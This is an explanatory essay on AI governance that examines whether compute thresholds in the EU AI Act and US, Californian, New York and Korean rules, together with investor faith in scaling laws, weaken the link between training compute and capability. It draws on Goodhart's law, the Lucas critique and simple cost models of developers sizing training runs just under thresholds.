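# Do Compute Thresholds and Commercial Incentives Loosen the Link Between Training Compute and AI Capability?

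## How did training compute become a legal threshold and a basis for investment?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and South Korea have used training compute to identify models whose developers have extra legal duties. AI companies have used the same tendency to persuade investors that a bigger, more expensive model will also be a better one. Both lawmakers and companies are using compute as a measurable proxy for what a model can do. Economists have long warned that a proxy may stop working once people gain or lose by it. How far that warning applies to compute depends on what the number measures and how closely it tracked capability in the first place.

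### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. It can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

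For a language model, a good estimate needs only two facts about the design. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The other is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments in the text that the model learns from. The rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the calculation to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token.

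Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient case because Meta published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with Meta's own total. It is roughly what 200,000 A100 chips would compute in a week at full speed, which chips never reach in real training runs.

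The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let companies estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one worked example, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilization, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. An outsider with records of chip use can therefore estimate a model's training compute without knowing anything about its design.

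Both calculations are simple for pre-training, the first and by far the longest stage for a model like Llama 3.1. Developers then refine the model in post-training and may also use other models to write training data for it. Rules differ on how much of the compute from these steps a developer must count.

### From compute to error, and from error to capability

The belief that more compute yields better models rests on scaling laws. During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, and its "loss" measures how wrong those predictions are on average. To find a scaling law, researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's loss, and fit an equation to the results. They can then use the equation to estimate the loss of a larger model before training it.

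A well-known version came from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, who trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / parameters^0.34 + 411 / tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is error that no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last one shrinks as it reads more. DeepMind's own Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which by the rule above is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The equation gives it a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, the predicted loss is 1.86. The removable part of the error has fallen by a little under a third. Another tenfold increase would remove a similar fraction of what is left, which is why steady progress along the curve demands budgets that multiply. (Researchers at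 Epoch AI later refitted the same data and got somewhat different constants. The shape survived.)

Training compute closely predicts a model's prediction error, but only for a given training method. The equation's constants are specific to one architecture, one way of training and one kind of data. A developer who finds a better method gets the same loss with less compute, and the equation does not predict when that will happen or how much compute it will save.

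The link from prediction error to useful or dangerous capability is looser. Buyers and regulators care about whether a model can fix a program or help someone make a weapon, and those abilities do not improve steadily. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives an example from the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication, but at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, the scores jumped well above chance.

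Some researchers argue that such jumps come from the scoring. If a sum earns credit only when every digit is right, a model can improve for a long time without its score rising. This is a fair point about the underlying process, but it helps regulators less, because a working exploit or a correct answer is often what matters to them, and the measure that would have shown smooth improvement may be obvious only afterward. On some tasks, larger models have even done worse than smaller ones, as Heim and Koessler note, although on some of these, performance improved again with further scaling.

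Post-training loosens the link further because it can add a lot of capability with comparatively little compute. Researchers express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Heim and Koessler cite estimates of 5 to 20 for the stronger techniques. Two models with the same pre-training compute can therefore differ a lot in capability by the time they reach users.

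A regulator must also infer harm from capability, and that inference depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training*, calling the proposition "training compute determines capability" false at the frontier because models now gain so much from inference compute, the computation spent when someone uses them, and from the software tools around them. That proposition was probably never strictly true, but thresholds require only that the most dangerous models are mostly among those that took the most computation to train.

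### Why lawmakers chose compute

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model is released has few things to measure. Capability tests would be more relevant, but they are slow and expensive, and nobody can run them before the model exists. The number of users is unknown until after release. Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, based their argument for using training compute on this problem.

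Their argument starts from the correlation between compute and capability, which they consider compute's most important feature and also its most disputed. Their other reasons are mostly about convenience, which matters a lot in a law. Developers plan large training runs carefully because they are expensive, so they know roughly how much compute a model will need before they begin. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle, because a cloud company can see how long a customer used its chips without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

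Training compute also indicates how much a developer spent. Assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. At that rate, the chip time for Llama 3.1 405B cost around $27 million. A threshold in this range excludes university groups and most start-ups without an explicit exemption. That protection weakens as chips improve, and the computation a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every two years.

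They recommend compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to study its risks. The results should determine what the developer must do about those risks. A crude filter is acceptable if crossing it leads only to a closer look. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

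They describe compute as hard to game, which matters more than their other claims for whether it can survive as a legal target. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without much reducing its general ability, whereas cutting the compute generally makes the model worse. They limit this claim to "a given model architecture and training algorithm." They acknowledge that better algorithms lower the compute a given capability requires, but class this as natural progress rather than evasion. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply from outside, because a developer with a legal reason to stay under a threshold and a developer with a tight budget would both look for the same efficiencies.

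Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and too changeable to put into law. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, and much of the disagreement is over that purpose. Compute is a poor measure of danger, and hardly anyone defends it as one, but in 2024 there was no obvious alternative for deciding whom to question first.

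### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The EU's AI Act set one ten times lower in 2024. That year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also used a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold but imposes weaker requirements.

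| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers | Presumption or definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Neither: an indicative criterion in non-binding guidelines |
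| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | As above | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Presumption, which the developer can contest |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Definition, pending one from the Commerce Department |
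| US AI Diffusion rule | 10^26 operations or more | Rescission announced May 2025, before companies had to comply | License to export the parameters of closed models | Definition |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning included | Took effect 1 January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Definition |
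| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | For large developers, a published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Definition |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP or more, set by decree | Took effect 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines | Risk assessment and mitigation over the model's life, with results to the ministry | Definition, alongside other conditions |

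Whether a model is covered can depend on where the threshold is set. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below every general threshold set at 10^26.

The legal role of each threshold, shown in the last column, matters as much as its value. Where compute is part of the definition, as in California, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations is outside the law however capable it is, and no official can bring it in. In the EU, the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* makes "high impact capabilities" the legal test, and a model over 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them until its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the capabilities or impact to be equivalent, so a developer who trained a very strong model with 9 × 10^24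 FLOP would avoid the presumption but might still face the duties.

Contesting the presumption is difficult. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which can mean before training starts. It may include arguments against the presumption, but the European Commission's guidelines require these to "manifestly" call it into question. Safety measures do not count in the model's favor, and the duties apply while officials decide. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day, so the standard changes as models improve, but the compute threshold has stayed the same. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not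 committed to updating it.

The European Commission set the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which does not appear in the Act. The Act's recitals mention models with at least a billion parameters, so the Commission looked at eight models of about that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It chose a round number in that range. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above the threshold may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and one below it may be general enough to qualify. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

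For the first year, the EU's duties applied but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand information, inspect a model, order a developer to reduce risks or take a model off the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed other parts of the AI Act, left these provisions on schedule, according to the National Law Review. In its notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission wrote that its AI Office would still start with technical discussions and use the new powers where those were not enough.

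The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. For a developer near 10^25 FLOP, the side of the threshold on which a model falls therefore has greater consequences than it did before August 2026, when the consequences were mostly paperwork and effects on reputation.

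### The same curve as a business case

Companies were investing on the basis of scaling laws before lawmakers took an interest in them. According to the figures Heim and Koessler use, the compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year, while the computation a dollar could buy was doubling only about every two years. Together, those rates imply that the cost of a leading training run nearly tripled every year. A company on that path has to raise far more money for each model than for the last, and raise it before the model exists. A scaling curve can help it persuade investors by forecasting the result.

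OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known demonstration that a large model's performance can be predicted from smaller training runs. Its researchers predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. They also forecast its success rate on a set of programming problems, though they said some abilities remained hard to predict. An investor could infer that prediction error was unlikely to make a very expensive run a waste of money.

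Anthropic used compute more directly in its case to investors. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a fundraising document in which the company planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic estimated that training it would take on the order of 10^25 FLOP, the figure the EU later adopted as its threshold, and cost a billion dollars over 18 months. Anthropic added that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch them. Beyond a scaling law, that argument requires that lower loss produce better abilities, that customers pay for those abilities, and that rivals not find a cheaper way to achieve them.

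In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used "to train and run it," and that spending more appeared to bring continuous and predictable gains. His claim was broader than the equations researchers fitted in 2020 and 2022, which related training compute to prediction error. Altman replaced prediction error with intelligence and included the resources used to run the model.

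## What do Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique predict about scaling laws?

Lawmakers and investors expect the past relation between compute and capability to hold for future models, and developers now gain or lose money depending on where their models fall on it. In the mid-1970s, two economists gave separate reasons why a relation may fail in such circumstances. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that statistical regularities tended to break down after central banks began to rely on them. Robert Lucas explained why equations that describe people's behavior under one policy may not predict their behavior under another. The two ideas overlap but concern different mistakes.

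### A money equation that failed within two years

In the late 1960s the Bank of England asked Goodhart to find out whether the amount of money people hold depends in a predictable way on incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) writes in *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, that the study, published in 1970, found a fairly stable relation for both narrow money and broad money, which also includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used the result as one argument for abolishing its ceilings on bank lending. If the demand for money responded reliably to interest rates, the Bank could control the money supply with interest rates alone.

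The ceilings were lifted in 1971. Over the next two years broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and Goodhart's equation became useless almost as soon as he had estimated it. He attributes this to the banks, which were now free to expand and competed for large deposits by offering ever higher interest rates. Eventually some customers could arguably make a profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. These deposits increased the money supply, although nobody meant to spend them.

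Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead, and the period also brought an oil shock and a property crash. But Goodhart noticed that such equations went wrong in most of the developed world, and did worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen to guide policy. In Britain, where the Bank of England preferred broad money, the equation for narrow money kept working.

Goodhart stated his law in a footnote to *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who restated the law in 1997 in an article on audits of British universities (McIntyre 2000).

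Goodhart's wording fits compute thresholds better than Strathern's, because regulators rely on the relation between compute and capability to decide whom to supervise, much as the Bank relied on its money equation. They don't intend 10^25 FLOP as a target for developers. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, uses Strathern's wording only to argue that a loosely defined FLOP count leaves loopholes. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) applies Strathern's wording more broadly and predicts that thresholds will miss harmful systems trained with little compute and catch harmless ones trained with a lot.

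Both works apply Goodhart's law to compute, but neither uses it to explain a documented case of avoidance. The law is weak evidence on its own. In a short first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called it a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Whether it holds for compute depends on the mechanism.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. In its setup, a regulator cares about one quantity but can observe only a proxy for it, and selects every case where the proxy exceeds a cutoff. A compute threshold works this way, with compute as the proxy for capability or danger.

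The mildest mechanism is regressional. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the highest proxy values will tend to have large errors too. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets a team that is taller than it is good. In the case of compute, some models use a lot because their developers trained them inefficiently. Hooker points out that Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many. (The gap in compute is smaller than that, because the Llama model read far more text per parameter.)

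Suppose that half of the variation in compute among models, on a logarithmic scale, is error of this sort. A model with 100 times the average compute should then perform, on average, like one with 10 times the average. This happens even if no one games the measure, and a regulator who knows the size of the error can correct for it. That is harder if some errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that normally distributed errors do little damage. But when very large errors are common enough relative to large values of the goal, then among the cases with the highest proxy values, a higher value goes with a worse result.

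Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves cases outside the range where the relation has been observed. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. A scaling law fitted to runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP on fresh human text is similarly uncertain at 10^27, where a developer may have to repeat text or use text written by other models. Investors push developers beyond the observed range more than regulators do, because they fund ever larger runs.

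In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link. For example, a large group of windmills placed according to wind data may slow the wind. Or suppose a government capped every training run at 10^25 FLOP because models below that level had always been weaker. They were weaker partly because their developers had less money for everything, including staff and data. A rich developer under the cap would still have that money, so its models would probably be stronger than earlier ones trained with the same compute.

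Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. The usual example, which may be untrue, is that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this, the agent finds and increases a cause of the proxy that the regulator overlooked, perhaps because that cause had never varied before. An AI developer near a threshold instead wants a low compute count, so it looks for overlooked causes of capability that do not raise the count, such as training on the outputs of a stronger model.

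Only the adversarial mechanism requires a developer to act against the regulator's purpose, so a weaker correlation between compute and capability is poor evidence of evasion on its own.

### Lucas's objection to using old equations for new policies

Economists advising governments used to fit equations to past data and use them to predict the effects of a proposed tax or interest rate. This method assumes that the fitted coefficients stay the same when the policy changes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected that the coefficients summarize people's decisions, such as how much to save or when to invest, and that people make those decisions partly in light of the policy. Economists were treating the coefficients θ as constant when they were really a function θ(λ) of the policy λ.

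Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his version, a business that sees the price of its product rise cannot tell whether customers want more of that product or whether all prices are rising. It guesses that both are partly true and produces a little more. An economist with data from a period of steady policy would find a reliable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government then tried to exploit this trade-off by keeping inflation permanently higher, businesses would come to expect it, and the extra output would disappear.

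Lucas also worked out how large such errors could be. Other economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if companies expected it to last forever. But companies that know the credit comes and goes have a strong reason to invest while they can get it. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method gave, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce the ratio somewhat. Both calculations assumed the same factories and machines, so the difference came entirely from the owners' expectations.

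Most of the evidence for a link between compute and capability comes from models that developers designed before any law gave them a reason to economize specifically on the compute it counts. They bought whatever mix of chips, data and research seemed cheapest. A threshold adds a cost when training compute crosses it, so a developer near that point may choose a different mix. The relation observed in earlier models was accurate for the choices developers made then, but it may not hold if they choose differently.

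Lucas stressed that an equation can forecast well and still be worthless for comparing policies, which is easy to miss with scaling laws. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was impressive, but OpenAI was predicting the result of its own training method. A regulator who sets a compute threshold needs to know which methods developers will use afterward, and the accuracy of OpenAI's forecast doesn't help predict this.

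Lucas's argument, unlike Goodhart's law, does not require that anyone use a measure for control. A subsidy for data centers, for instance, could change the relation between compute and capability by changing what developers find it cheapest to do, even if its terms referred to neither. Goodhart wrote that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is more general, because it also covers the behavior of the authorities. Officials who have set a target like to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to do so. An agency that had to prove its threshold caught the most dangerous models would have a reason not to look very hard for strong models below it.

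Lucas thought economists could estimate how people respond to a rule that is public, stable and well understood, because people settle into a response, but not when officials keep changing course without explanation. Expectations matter for compute thresholds in a similar way. A developer who thinks the EU will soon raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 has little reason to redesign a training run to stay below 10^25.

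### What a law can change

For a fixed training method, loss falls with compute in a regular way, and legislation cannot change that relation. Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique therefore seem not to apply to it. But regulators do not rely on that relation alone.

Trygve Haavelmo described the difference three decades before Lucas. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), he imagined someone who drives a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The resulting chart could be accurate enough to drive by, but it could fail at any time because it depends on the condition of every part of the car. By contrast, the laws of friction and thermodynamics apply to a part of the engine whatever happens to the others. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the degree that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. He added that a relation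 derived by combining several others is usually less autonomous than any of them.

The scaling law for a given training method is highly autonomous with respect to legislation. The relation between compute and capability across all the models companies have released is less autonomous, more like the pedal chart. It depends on scaling laws, but also on the methods developers chose, the data they could get, the stronger models they could learn from and how much post-training they did. Legislation can change all of these except the scaling laws.

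Haavelmo warned against confusing a relationship's autonomy with its past accuracy. The pedal chart may stay accurate for years if nobody changes the engine. For more than a decade, bigger training runs produced better models, but nobody then had a legal reason to separate compute from capability. That record is good evidence about the past but weaker evidence about what will happen now that some developers have such a reason.

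In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), the philosopher James Woodward calls a relation invariant if it would continue to hold when something from outside changes one of its variables. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm because low air pressure causes both, but nailing the needle to a low reading does not bring rain. Invariance comes in degrees, and a relation may hold under some changes and fail under others. Researchers who fit scaling laws run this kind of test by changing the variables themselves. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind, for example, set each model's size and amount of training text. The correlation between compute and capability across companies' released models has not been tested this way, because each developer chose its compute together with everything else.

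Unlike a barometer reading, which has no effect on the weather, compute does improve a model. But a threshold fails one of Woodward's conditions for a clean intervention, that the change affect the outcome only through the variable in question. A rule that discourages compute also encourages developers to spend more on data or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which raise capability separately. So even a regulator who knew exactly how much capability a given amount of compute adds could not predict a threshold's effect from that alone.

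### The multiplier model

A small model shows what goes wrong. Let C be counted compute, and let m be a multiplier for everything that adds capability while adding little or nothing to the count. Suppose a model's score on some test depends on the product of the two:

score = 50 + 10 × log10(m × C / 10^25)

On an arbitrary scale, a past model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 50, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. For past models, m is 1, meaning they all had about the same help from uncounted sources.

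| Counted compute C | Multiplier m | Performs like a past run of | Score | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | 1 | 9 × 10^24 | 49.5 | No |
| 9 × 10^24 | 4 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 55.6 | No |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | 1 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 55.6 | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.5 | 6 × 10^24 | 47.8 | Yes |

A regulator who knows only the old data expects a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to score 49.5, just below the score expected at the threshold. If its developer has raised m to 4, the model performs like a past run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The model in the last row, from an inefficient developer, is also over the threshold but is weaker than either.

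A multiplier of 4 is not unusually high, since Heim and Koessler cite compute-equivalent gains of 5 to 20 for the stronger post-training techniques. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three sources of such gains: distillation, extra inference compute, and fine-tuning, which usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

Inference compute fits the model particularly well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities inside them, that sum behaves like C times a multiplier, m. If inference compute had half the weight of training compute, using 16 times as much of it would multiply m by 4, the square root of 16. These gains may have a limit, since Ord (2025), in *Inference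 Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that many techniques stop helping after a certain point. However, he also describes OpenAI increasing inference compute 10,000-fold, from its smallest reasoning model to o3, without reaching a plateau.

No statistical analysis of the old data would have revealed m, because m never varied. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular set of data it explains. In the old data, m has a large potential influence but no factual influence. Haavelmo thought economists often had the most trouble when their data looked simpler than theory suggested, because they were then tempted to leave out the factor that would later explain a break.

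The regulator's best response depends on who has raised m. If a better training method raises m to 4 across the industry, ranking models by compute still works, and the regulator can lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10^24 to catch the same level of capability as before. If only the developers near the threshold raise m, no single threshold will work. A threshold of 2.5 × 10^24 would also catch many ordinary models that the old one correctly excluded, and it would give their developers a reason to raise m too.

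Refitting the equation to new data could make matters worse. Suppose the new data consist of the two models that score 55.6, one with four times the counted compute of the other. Doubling the compute behind either model, with m unchanged, would still add 3 points. But a line through the two points is flat, so the regulator might conclude that compute no longer matters.

The same model shows when raising m is worthwhile for a developer. Suppose a developer wants the performance of a past run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of chip rental costs, a run of that size costs about $25 million. The smaller run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $6 million, plus the cost of raising m to 4. If raising m costs $24 million in data and research (an invented figure), the total is $30 million and the larger run is cheaper. But if crossing the threshold brings duties that cost the developer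 more than about $5 million, the smaller run is cheaper. If many developers chose the smaller run, their models would cluster just under the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

Now suppose that research makes it easier to raise m, and the cost falls from $24 million to $15 million. The smaller run is then cheaper with or without a law, and every sensible developer would choose it. Lucas made a similar concession in a footnote, where he wrote that technological change also shifts the coefficients in economists' equations. In this example, the law is responsible only for smaller runs that would have been the more expensive choice without it. An outsider who sees a strong model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of counted compute cannot tell which kind it is without knowing the developer's costs. (A single m is also a simplification. A technique that makes a model much better at programming may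 do nothing for its knowledge of biology.)

### Why Moore's law survived as a target

The strongest counterexample to Goodhart's law comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. By then chipmakers were starting to treat the prediction as a schedule. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, engineers had to deliver the breakthroughs that would keep the industry in line with the law. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that the law had become something that "almost drove" the industry instead of only recording its progress.

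Industry associations from several countries eventually wrote the schedule down as a shared roadmap, which a US government web page, *Extending Moore's Law*, describes as a plan for sustaining the law. A roadmap could help because each new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from different suppliers, and each supplier is reluctant to invest unless the others will be ready at the same time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* also describes companies that kept up the pace because they feared falling behind their competitors.

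How much the target contributed to Moore's law is uncertain, because there is no semiconductor industry without a roadmap to compare, and competition might have produced much the same pace. Many of the people who call the law self-fulfilling also work in the industry, including those at the equipment maker ASML, whose page *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* describes it as a target that chipmakers set for themselves. Mollick (2006) found the praise for the law hard to reconcile with its actual performance. Targeting also could not sustain the law indefinitely. According to *Looking to the Future*, the roadmap's organizers planned no further editions after the one that appeared around 2016, and a broader roadmap for devices and systems replaced it. But the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades while the industry aimed at it, which counts against the idea that targeting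 a regularity destroys it.

Chipmakers had different incentives from the British banks. They wanted the faster and cheaper chips that the transistor count stood for, because customers paid for them. The main way to raise the count was to make transistors smaller, which for a long time also improved the chips. The banks, by contrast, could enlarge the money supply with deposits that nobody intended to spend. Chipmakers also let a measure become inaccurate when it was easy to do so. They once named each generation after the size of a physical feature, but names such as "5 nanometer" no longer match the dimensions of any part of the transistor.

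A target can therefore stabilize the relationship between a measure and what it represents when the people who control the measure want both, and the easiest way to move the measure also produces what it represents. The target weakens that relationship when they would rather have one without the other and can do so with reasonable effort.

Investors' faith in scaling, like Moore's law, can be partly self-fulfilling. Companies that expect larger training runs to produce better models raise the money for them, and both the companies and their investors want the models to be better. But this mainly sustains the growth of compute, and a company can report its spending on chips more easily than it can prove how much that spending improved its models.

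A developer just below a legal threshold is more like one of the banks. It wants capability but would prefer a low compute count, and the multiplier gives it ways to get both. Manheim and Garrabrant note that Goodhart effects depend on how much effort goes into optimizing the proxy. Here that effort depends on how burdensome it is to cross the threshold. Few developers would redesign a $25 million training run to avoid $200,000 of paperwork, but more might do so to avoid outside scrutiny, a delayed release or the risk of a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover.

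## Do developers size training runs to stay just under legal thresholds?

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to train with slightly less compute, which is lawful and needs no special technique. Economists call a rule like the EU's a notch because a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in cost or duty. If a model took 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP to train, its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report incidents and protect it against theft. At 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2% less, none of these duties applies unless the Commission designates the model anyway. If enough developers respond to the notch, training runs will bunch just below it.

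Developers can size a run to stay just under a threshold because, as Heim and Koessler note, they can estimate its compute before it starts. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore knows that it will cross the EU's threshold, and that cutting the compute by a little over a sixth would keep it under.

### What a smaller run gives up

Hoffmann's scaling law gives a rough idea of what such a cut does to the model. Reducible error is the part of the prediction error that scaling can remove. If the developer divides compute well between parameters and text, this error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.15. (The exponent comes from the two in Hoffmann's equation: 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15.) So:

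reducible error after the cut / reducible error before = (planned compute / reduced compute)^0.15

Cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP raises the reducible error by about 3%. The loss in Hoffmann's equation rises by less than 0.005 from about 1.85, a difference few users would notice. Cutting a run from 5 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP raises the reducible error by about 27%, which would undo more than two-thirds of a tenfold increase in compute.

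Putting a price on this takes two more assumptions. Suppose the developer chose its original plan well, so that slightly more or less compute would have gained it nothing. Suppose also that the model's value rises in proportion as its reducible error falls. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million in chip time for 10^25 FLOP, the results are:

| Planned run (FLOP) | Rise in reducible error if cut to 9.9 × 10^24 | Chip time saved | Value lost | Net cost of staying under |
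|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 3% | $1.5 million | $1.6 million | $0.2 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | 11% | $7 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| 5 × 10^25 | 27% | $28 million | $64 million | $36 million |
| 10^26 | 41% | $63 million | $194 million | $130 million |

The net cost rises much faster than the size of the cut, because a developer far above the threshold gives up compute that was worth much more than it cost, while one just over it gives up compute that was barely worth buying. The dollar amounts are illustrative. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a short analysis from March 2024, Jack Clark gets almost the same chip cost but adds 50% for bugs and failed runs. Doing the same here would raise every amount in the table by 50%.

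The cost of the legal duties is harder to estimate. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, expected developers above a threshold to spend "a lot of time dealing with government agencies" but gave no figure. Lawyers' summaries such as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) give the maximum fine for breaking the rules, which is little help in estimating the cost of following them. By the table's figures, if the duties cost $3 million, a developer would gain by cutting any run planned at between 10^25 and a little under 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The duties would have to cost $36 million before a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would gain by cutting it.

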